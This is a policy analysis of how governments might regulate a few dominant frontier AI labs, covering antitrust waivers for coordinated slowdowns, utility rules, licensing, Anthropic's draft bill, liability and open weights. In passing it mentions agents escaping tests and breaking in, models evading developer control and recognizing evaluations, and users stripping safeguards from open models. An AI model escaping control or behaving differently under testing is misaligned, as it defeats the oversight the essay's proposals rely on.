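Critics see the labs' request as an attempt to shield themselves from competition with the government's help. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) cites the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. According to the newspaper, Amodei plays both parts, since his evaluators would be a burden on his own lab but not on its rivals until the state imposed it on them too.

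The cost of outside evaluation would weigh more heavily on smaller labs. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. A new lab with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 40 percent of it on the same contract. The article also questions the evaluators' independence, noting that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

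Even without newcomers, customers could lose from an agreement. Competition has made labs improve their models and cut prices, as Anthropic did in September after OpenAI's much larger cut. Labs that knew nobody would release a better model for six months would have less reason to do either. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's own request as narrow. A broader exemption would let labs make more commercial decisions together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

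One good reply from the labs is that a company that wanted only to burden others would not have accepted evaluators first. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) calls that commitment credible because it requires the company to spend money and give up confidentiality, though the article is sceptical of the rest of the plan. It also argues that better containment of tests, faster incident reports and full liability for negligence could deal with escaped agents without any agreement on pace. Those measures would help with accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but would do less to stop a lab from skipping slow tests because its rival is a month behind.

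A voluntary pause by the leaders would also help newcomers and open-weight developers catch up, so in that respect it is a poor way to protect incumbents. The critics' case is much stronger when regulation extends the same limits to those outsiders, which is the combination Ferguson objected to. A threshold based on a model's abilities could spare smaller developers, but any that caught up with the frontier would then have to stop there too.

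If the government set the pace, the labs would have less need for an antitrust exemption, because each would be following a law rather than an agreement with its competitors. Officials would then have to decide how long labs should wait, and the labs would lobby them about it.

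## What rules have been proposed for a market with a few dominant developers?

If Congress set the pace of AI development, labs would not have to rely on one another's promises, but officials would need powers over a few very rich companies. Governments have held such powers over railways, telephone networks and electricity suppliers for more than a century, and most proposals for AI draw on that history. Some would treat a dominant lab as a public utility. Others would require labs to get permission before releasing or even training a model, or would change who receives the profits.

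Congress has not passed any of these proposals. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described American AI legislation as largely stalled at the end of November, though that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

### The natural-monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year developing models and $1 on each unit of work the models do, and customers want 10 billion units a year. A single lab could cover its costs by charging $2 a unit. Four labs that split the market equally would each have to charge $5, because customers would be paying for development four times.

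Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, argued that some machine-learning applications are natural monopolies, because they cost a great deal to develop and a system with more users can learn from more data. Vipra and Korinek (2023) saw the same tendency among the most capable models in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They wanted antitrust authorities to keep the market open to newcomers, and regulators to hold the leading firms to standards for safety, privacy, reliability and similar matters.

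Anthropic partly fits the argument for utility regulation, since most of its spending on computing goes to work other than serving customers. But demand has grown so fast that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all pay for their own development, and their models are only weeks or months apart. Four labs may also find better methods than one would, so the duplicated work is not all waste. So far, the market has not become as concentrated as the argument assumes.

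### What a utility would have to do

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) covers the whole AI supply chain, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, and draws on the rules that governed older utilities. Those rules would affect a frontier lab's restraint in different ways.

| Rule | What the lab would have to do | Effect on restraint |
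|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Sell to every customer who meets published terms | Makes it harder to give a risky model only to selected customers |
| Non-discrimination | Offer competitors the same access and prices as its own products | Shrinks the prize, because the lab cannot use its model to take over other markets |
| Separation of business lines | Stay out of related businesses, such as cloud computing | Removes conflicts of interest, but also a source of patient money |
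| Price control | Charge prices that a regulator approves | Shrinks the prize and steadies income, but distorts spending |

A strict duty to serve might have prevented Anthropic from choosing which organizations could use Mythos, a model that was very good at hacking. It might also have required Anthropic to sell to the Pentagon for uses the company had refused. Electricity companies can refuse to connect a building with dangerous wiring, and a similar exception could work for AI if someone other than the lab decides what counts as dangerous.

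Separation would stop Amazon, Google and Microsoft from being Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors at once. It could also have cut DeepMind off from the search profits that paid for its early research.

Price control can lead a utility to buy more equipment than it needs, as *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) showed. Regulators often let a utility charge enough to cover its running costs plus a percentage return on its capital, meaning the money it has put into buildings and equipment. If that return is higher than the utility's cost of raising that money, buying extra equipment increases its profit.

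Suppose a lab's capital costs 10 percent a year and the regulator allows a return of 12 percent. The lab can do the same work in two ways.

| $ billion | Fewer data centres | More data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Money in data centres | 10 | 16 |
| Yearly running costs | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total yearly cost, with capital at 10% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Revenue the regulator permits | 2.2 | 2.52 |
| Profit after paying for capital | 0.2 | 0.32 |

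The lab chooses more data centres, although they cost $0.2 billion a year more and customers pay $0.32 billion more. Besides wasting money, this distortion favours faster development over safety, because spare chips help a lab train its next model sooner, while safety researchers' salaries are a running cost that earns no return. A regulator could allow a return on safety spending too, but the lab would then have a reason to call more of its work safety.

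Studies of American electricity companies found mixed evidence for the effect. Regulators can avoid it with a fixed price cap, which lets a company keep whatever it saves, but a lab under a cap would profit from cutting tests. Both methods are slow. Utility price reviews often take most of a year, while at the rates in *The Price of Progress*, the cost of a given level of AI performance can fall three- to sixfold in nine months.

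### From Altman's licence to Anthropic's framework

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw those licences. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out three building blocks for regulation: safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what labs are doing, and ways to enforce the standards, which could include licences. Its many authors included Korinek and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

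Anthropic at first favoured disclosure rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that early laws might have imposed pointless duties while missing the main dangers, because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take. He thought Mythos Preview had since made this clear for hacking, and proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test each powerful model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, its risk of escaping control, and its ability to automate research that makes those dangers worse. The government could then block a model's release.

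Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published the same month, proposes detailed rules for any developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would have to publish a risk report every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review.

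Under the framework, lawmakers could let a government agency stop a dangerous model by fining the developer, forbidding further releases or, in extreme cases, restricting models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court, or let it act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, rather than on its own view of the risk.

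### The October draft bill

Anthropic's first draft bill based on the framework adopted the narrowest of these options. The company had been circulating the draft in Congress before Politico published it in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that this would have excluded AI-powered fraud and any model likely to kill only a few people.

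Under a draft bill pitched by Anthropic, only the Commerce Department could have sought to suspend a model, and it would have had to ask a federal judge. Washington had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA. The draft would have stopped officials from doing that again on their own authority. It would also have replaced some state rules, including those on third-party audits, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

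Many safety advocates objected to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft put Anthropic's business interests first and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical. He called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, in comments that Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in the summer, would give officials broad power to write rules and an emergency power to shut models down. Bullock thought limiting those powers could make sense to someone who feared that a president would use them against a lab he disliked.

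Anthropic soon promised changes, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team, said the draft had left out limits on the pace of development because those ideas were too new to put into legal language. His statement appears in a second post by thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino added that a new version would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

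### The five principles of November

Amodei's essay of 30 November went much further than the draft. Mynavi News sets out its five principles for federal law:

1. Developers would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would publicly report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models, and officials could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
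3. Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access to the company as its employees.
4. A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. Officials could stop the training or use of a model that reached a given level of capability without safeguards to match.

The second principle would let officials stop a lab from training a model or using it internally, whereas Amodei's June proposal would only have let them block or reverse a model's release. This would make it much harder for a lab to keep its most dangerous systems out of regulators' sight.

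If a lab released models every three months, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus, the waiting period in the fourth principle would take up most or all of the time between releases, so each new model would contribute little to the next one. Researchers could still use the previous model, so progress would slow but not stop.

The effect on leads depends on which models have to wait. Anthropic's 14-day trial covers models that advance the frontier. If the law used that definition, a follower whose new model only matched the leader's could use it immediately while the leader waited. If the law instead compared each model with the same company's previous one, every lab would wait. The first definition would shorten leads, which would reduce the gain from arriving first but also the leader's room for caution.

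For the fifth principle, Amodei considered either capping the computing power that labs spend on research or setting a safety requirement that rises with capability. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) reports that he prefers the second because it rewards labs for making models safer, while a cap only slows labs down. The requirement would also address a problem in Gan's race model, in which labs that do more safety research use some of the benefit to go faster, because a lab could speed up only as far as its safeguards allowed. However, compliance would be harder to measure than under a cap. Officials can count chips, but they have no agreed way to score a model's safety, and models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

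Amodei combined these limits with tighter export controls on chips. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argued that a longer American lead over China would give companies room to develop models more carefully. That lead would protect all the American labs from Chinese competition, so it would not by itself give any of them a reason to race the others. But without the domestic rules it would not restrain any of them either, and Congress could easily pass the export controls alone.

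OpenAI published its proposal for limits on superintelligence the same day. UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### What is already law

The American laws in force mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report regularly to the state on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act has a similar revenue threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also passed a law in 2026.

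| | Independent check | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not required | None, only fines |
| Anthropic's June framework | At least one outside evaluator | A government agency, possibly through a court |
| October draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, for an imminent large disaster |
| November principles | Official or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the lab | Officials, over training, internal use and release |

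The government has stopped models without a licensing law, as happened to Anthropic in June. Such a law would therefore limit officials' power as well as add to it, because it would specify what they had to prove. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

Evaluators inside the labs depend on the labs' consent. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it once a finding threatened to delay training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of entry. One commenter estimated that a new federal pacing law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the September 11 attacks and during the pandemic.

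### How a licence creates a moat

Suppose a new lab spends $300 million a month and regulators take three months to approve its first model. It must raise another $900 million before it earns anything. An established lab waits just as long for its next model, but it keeps selling the previous one. The rule therefore costs the newcomer much more, even if officials apply it identically to both companies.

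Size thresholds exempt small companies, but not every newcomer. Anthropic's framework would cover a lab that spent more than $1 billion a year on research even if it had no customers, and such a lab would be among the most likely to challenge the leaders. Raising the threshold would let it compete, but would also leave a potentially dangerous model untested. The framework acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually have to replace the one based on computing power.

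The threat of losing its licence could also make a dominant lab more careful, if the lab believed officials would revoke it. By the earlier calculation, if a lab is certain to lose its franchise value in a disaster, the smallest risk it will pay to test for is a quarter as large as it would be if the lab had a one-in-four chance of losing that value. Officials would hesitate to revoke the licence if hospitals and government departments relied on the lab and had no alternative.

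Announcing that only a few labs would be licensed could also speed up the race, because every lab would hurry to qualify before the licences ran out.

### The charge of capture

David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that would suit it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar charge against the November essay. Freedom Bunker reports that he argued that rules written for labs with large legal teams let those labs write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but didn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off.

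The second complaint is unfair to Amodei's wider proposals. In June he asked for protection against political favouritism, and the framework would require officials to hold equally capable models to the same standards. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok answered the first complaint by arguing that real capture usually happens over years and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and mostly distrust the industry.

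Tabarrok's description does not fit the October draft, which Anthropic shared privately with a few congressional offices. The draft also weakened the government's powers over Anthropic, so this form of capture protected a lab from its regulator, not from its competitors. Publicity then forced the company to promise changes within days, which supports Tabarrok's point that open debate makes capture harder.

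Independent evaluators could be captured too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest ratings failed. The October draft would have let labs pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Anthropic's framework has stronger protections. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random, a common fund could pay them, and they could be required to wait before taking a job at a lab they had reviewed. These protections matter most when there are few labs, because an evaluator that offends one of three clients may lose a third of its market.

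### Public ownership

A government could own a frontier lab outright, run its own lab alongside private ones, or buy shares in them. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further and proposes giving a single international institution the exclusive right to build advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stop. This would end the race if every major country joined. If some refused, the project would be racing against them, with more money than any company and weaker outside checks. Amodei wrote in June that he worried AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

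A public lab competing with private ones, sometimes called a public option, would do less about the race but would give officials an alternative supplier and their own experts. Keeping such a lab at the frontier would be expensive. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating costs were running at about $42 billion a year, more than four times the US National Science Foundation's 2024 budget. A cheaper public lab could study safety and test private companies' models without staying at the frontier.

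Buying shares is the weakest of these options as a safety measure, because it gives the government a financial interest in the lab moving quickly. A 10 percent stake in OpenAI at its reported $1.4 trillion valuation would be worth $140 billion. If blocking a release reduced the company's value by 5 percent, the Treasury would lose $7 billion.

### The windfall clause in a race

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. Bova and colleagues added this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams.

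Suppose enmity is 0.5, so losing is half as bad as a disaster, and the teams value donated money four-fifths as much as money they keep. Under the clause, a losing team benefits from the winner's donations. If the winner gives away 83 percent of the prize, losing is only 10 percent worse than winning, and the follower has much less reason to cut corners. The table applies Bova and colleagues' formulas to the leads from the earlier example.

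| | One month ahead | Four months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level without a clause | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Pledge needed for full safety | 83% | 24% |
| Leader's expected payoff without a clause | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Leader's expected payoff with the clause | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Under the clause, the leader with the short lead gives away most of the prize but still expects to gain four times as much as it would without it, because its project's chance of success rises from one in five to certainty. Labs in a close race have the strongest reason to sign, since the clause helps most when the race is most dangerous. A leader far enough ahead to take full safety precautions anyway would only lose money by signing.

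Teams that know nothing about their positions may also agree. In Bova and colleagues' main example, with two teams, both would pledge the entire prize if they valued donations at least 60 percent as much as their own profits. Each could make its pledge depend on every competitor signing, so that no team would be the only one giving up money. The results depend on how much the teams value the causes that receive the money. If they value donations no more than a disaster, the pledge does not change their behaviour.

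The winner might also break its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it could become powerful enough to disrupt the courts. OpenAI's cap on investor returns is a less dramatic precedent. In 2019 the company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in its 2025 reorganization, long before any investor reached it.

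Some members of Congress have proposed heavy taxes on AI companies, which would not depend on the companies' promises. In Gan's race model, labs hurry because the prize is a large share of the industry's value, so the effect of a tax would depend on its design. A flat tax on all profits would leave that share the same and slow nobody down. If a tax took half of the prize alone, a monthly safety gain of about 5.8 percent would be enough to make each of the three labs willing to wait, down from 8.3 percent. An American tax of this kind would not reduce a foreign winner's prize.

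## Which safety rules would work if models became interchangeable?

If models became interchangeable, many developers would compete on thin margins and none would win the market, so a tax on the winner's profits would do little. Customers on Vercel have already moved much of their routine work to cheap open models. Developers in that market would have less reason to race, but also little money for safety tests. Officials would have more companies to inspect. Revoking a company's licence would also achieve less, because people could keep using copies of its models they had already downloaded.

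### The same cost for every seller

Suppose interchangeable models sell for $1 per unit of work and cost 95 cents to provide, and proper safety tests would add 10 cents. If only one developer ran the tests, it would lose 5 cents a unit at the market price, or lose its customers if it charged more. If the law required every developer to run them, the price would rise to about $1.10, so customers would pay for the tests and each developer would keep its 5-cent profit per unit.

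A minimum standard also raises the reward for cheating. A developer that skipped the tests could undercut everyone at $1.09 and earn 14 cents a unit instead of 5. The rule therefore needs inspectors who can catch cheating. The fixed cost of testing also favours large sellers. In Tsoy's model of ordinary accidents, minimum safety levels raise investment, but strict ones cut profits and might drive the AI provider out of the market.

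### Europe's minimum standard

The EU's AI Act sets such a standard for anyone who sells general-purpose models in Europe. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this group. A dangerous model trained with less computation would not face the stricter duties unless the European Commission added it to the group.

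The duties took effect in 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also cut a company off from the EU market, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) notes, so the rules reach American and Chinese developers.

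A fine based on turnover is a greater threat to a company with thin margins. A developer with €1 billion in revenue could owe up to €30 million, which is a tenth of its profit at a 30 percent operating margin and three-fifths at 5 percent. The threat is weaker for a foreign developer that gives its weights away, because it has few European sales to lose and the Commission may struggle to collect the fine.

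Enforcement so far has consisted mostly of formal requests for information, the first of which the AI Office sent in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets: one covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She also said that intense global competition created a clear danger of companies releasing products they had not tested enough.

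In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their agents' break-ins, including how the companies had changed their safety practices. No fine or order to withdraw a model appears to have followed by early December.

Critics think the Commission cannot check enough of what companies tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify computing use and test results. The AI Office added 38 people for enforcement. If inspecting one lab properly takes ten experts, as in the earlier example, they could cover only three labs, though the office already had other staff. It has also opened a confidential channel for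 whistleblowers, who may be a cheaper source of information than inspections.

The rules also leave a gap before release. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply while a company is testing a model, unless the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this reading will lead to legal disputes.

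### Developers too poor to deter

Liability works without inspectors because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. But the company must be able to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one. His example of such a company is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

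Suppose an AI model could cause $10 billion in harm, and $3 million of tests would cut the chance of that harm from 2 percent to 1 percent, reducing expected harm by $100 million. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, which here means skipping the tests.

| Developer's assets | Expected payments avoided by testing, strict liability | Expected payments avoided by testing, negligence | Does it run the $3 million tests? |
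|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $2 million | No |
| $200 million | $2 million | $4 million | Only under negligence |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Yes |

A negligence rule gives poorer developers a stronger incentive to test than strict liability does, because testing removes their liability entirely instead of halving the chance of it. But a court has to know what counts as adequate care, and experts do not agree on how to test a model for rare disasters. A legal minimum standard for testing could define adequate care.

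If models became interchangeable, more developers would move towards the top of the table. A company also loses its franchise value when it goes bankrupt, but a company with thin margins has little franchise value to lose. Victims might also be unable to show which of twenty similar models a criminal had used.

Insurance could increase the money at stake, but a developer with few assets has little reason to buy it, because most of the premium would cover losses it could never have paid. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) therefore studies laws that require companies to insure. Suppose strict liability applies and the developer with $200 million must buy $2 billion of cover. A fair premium is $40 million without the tests and $20 million with them, so spending $3 million on the tests saves the developer $20 million in premiums.

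This depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the developer was careful. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and paying it leaves the developer with only $160 million to lose. Testing then reduces the developer's expected losses by $1.6 million instead of $2 million, so compulsory insurance makes it slightly less careful. Insurers could hire the same evaluators that labs use, but they would have almost no record of past disasters to base prices on. For open-weight models, they would also have to predict what strangers might do to the model after release.

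A government could instead admit only developers with enough assets. In Shavell's model this keeps out the least careful companies but does not make the others more careful. Either requirement can also exclude a newcomer whose work would do more good than harm.

### When cheaper computing power makes things worse

Subsidized chips could help labs that cannot afford safety research, but a lab could also use them to build a stronger model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied which effect is larger. In their model, each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning a race, and safety, which raises its chance of avoiding a disaster.

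The result depends on how quickly safety improves with the computing power used for it (α), how quickly performance improves with the computing power used for it (β), and how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance rises (θ). If a lab doubles the computing power it uses for both, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). In the table, α and β are both 0.5, and the starting odds of avoiding a disaster are four to one.

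| θ | Change in the odds when spending doubles | Chance of avoiding a disaster, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% better | 83% |
| 1 | None | 80% |
| 1.5 | 16% worse | 77% |

The same cutoff holds when identical labs adjust to one another. Cheaper computing power makes them less safe whenever θ is greater than α ÷ β, and a tax on chips would then help. Nobody has measured θ for dangerous capabilities, so a government could not be sure whether to subsidize computing power or tax it. A tax in one country would also not affect developers elsewhere.

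A small subsidy to a single lab can reduce safety, but a large enough one brings the chance of a disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can concentrate on safety. That would replace a market of interchangeable models with a dominant developer that is hard to keep in check. The result also assumes that a lab gains nothing from better performance except a higher chance of winning.

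Subsidizing the most careful lab is not a safe rule either. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing a lab that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals can backfire, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. When labs differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often better to subsidize the one with less to lose, because the lab with more to lose sacrifices less safety to compete. These findings come from solving a model numerically for many sets of values, not from proofs. The model also describes a race for a prize, so it fits a market with interchangeable AI models only while labs still hope to pull ahead.

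A government could give labs grants that cover only safety work. But a lab already spending $20 million on safety could take a $20 million grant and move its own money to development. A grant that required the lab to spend more on safety than before would prevent this, if officials could define safety work and audit it.

### Public money for safety research

In the earlier free-riding example, a $100 million method would save each of four labs $50 million. If there were twenty developers, each with a franchise worth $5 billion rather than $100 billion, the method would save each of them $2.5 million, or $50 million in total. They would lose money on it even if they split the cost. If a disaster would cost outsiders $50 billion, the same method would prevent $500 million of expected harm to them. Commoditization therefore strengthens the case for governments to pay for safety research.

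Open models make this research easier to do outside the labs, because a university can study their inner workings without asking permission. But public researchers would still lack the labs' computing power and unreleased models, and developers would have to adopt the results. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to copy constitutional AI, but it would probably take a rule to make developers adopt a method that protected only third parties.

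### Duties on clouds and deployers

Many companies can run an open model and sell access to it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks, and says that competition among them pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A law could require these hosts to check who their customers are, filter dangerous requests and report misuse. This would restore some of the protection lost when a developer publishes a model's weights.

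In the earlier example, an unprotected model caused one unit of harm a month and a protected one 0.2. If half the criminals used hosts that restored the safeguards and the other half ran the model themselves, monthly harm would be 0.6. Harm would rise again if the first group bought their own hardware or found a host abroad. If hosts had to report very large training runs, officials could also learn of a new model before its release, but this rule would catch fewer models as training became cheaper.

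Large cloud companies can also pay damages that a small developer cannot. Economists have studied making a richer business partner liable for a poorer company's accidents, and Shavell lists this among the alternatives to compulsory insurance. A cloud company facing such liability would ask for proof of testing before hosting a model. It might also drop small developers whose fees were not worth the risk.

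Deployers, the organizations that use AI in their own work, know most about what could go wrong in a particular setting. From December 2027, the EU will require some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has also set up a way for companies that build on other firms' models to report problems. These measures suit harms to a hospital's patients or a bank's customers, but they don't address criminals who download a model for their own use.

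### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials considered restricting Chinese open models. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies opposed premature restrictions in an open letter. According to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, they argued that open models let outside researchers examine them, find weaknesses and build safeguards, and keep the public from depending on one company's system.

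Events support parts of this case. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its servers, safeguards on a commercial model blocked its work, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Open weights also allow inspection that a developer cannot withdraw. Government testers could run DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, while METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's consent.

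Outsiders can find a flaw in a model more easily than they can get every copy fixed. A closed lab can correct its model for all its customers at once, but an open developer can only publish a new version, and criminals will keep the old one. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) notes that Hugging Face hosts thousands of copies of open models whose safeguards users have deliberately removed.

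Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denied ever seeking a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disputed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and Senator Mark Warner made a similar proposal, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.

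Both sides have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models. It also relays a *New York Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese models, which put pressure on their prices. OpenAI signed the letter despite this reported lobbying.

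Requiring a test before release is the most promising rule for open weights, because the developer can still decide to withhold the model. Developers currently judge for themselves whether a model is safe to release. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. Özcan and colleagues call this kind of comparison a moving target. If each release could be 10 percent more dangerous than the last, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model before the first. They want shared thresholds instead, along with research on safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

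No national test can stop a foreign developer from publishing a model. The White House reportedly preferred bans on specific Chinese models to a general ban, but a ban mainly affects companies that obey it. The Manhattan Institute proposes competing with Chinese models instead. American labs would get antitrust protection for cooperating on security. In return, they would release capable open models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to replace Chinese ones and still safe to publish, and the institute admits that the range of models meeting both conditions may be narrow.

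### Preparing for what will spread anyway

Rules on developers can delay a dangerous capability, but somebody will eventually release a model that has it or run one without safeguards. Governments can use the delay to reduce the harm, for example by paying for repairs to widely used software or stockpiling protective equipment. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses and do not require developers' cooperation.

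Giving defenders early access to a model helps more when they can act quickly. Software companies can fix many flaws within weeks of learning about them, so early access to a hacking model is valuable even if open models catch up in six or seven months. Defending against biological attacks may be much harder. Amodei fears that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defences would take years to build.

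If those defences took three years and open models trailed the frontier by seven months, work would have to begin 29 months before any lab had the capability. No company would earn much from starting that early, and a government would have to pay without knowing which capability would arrive first.
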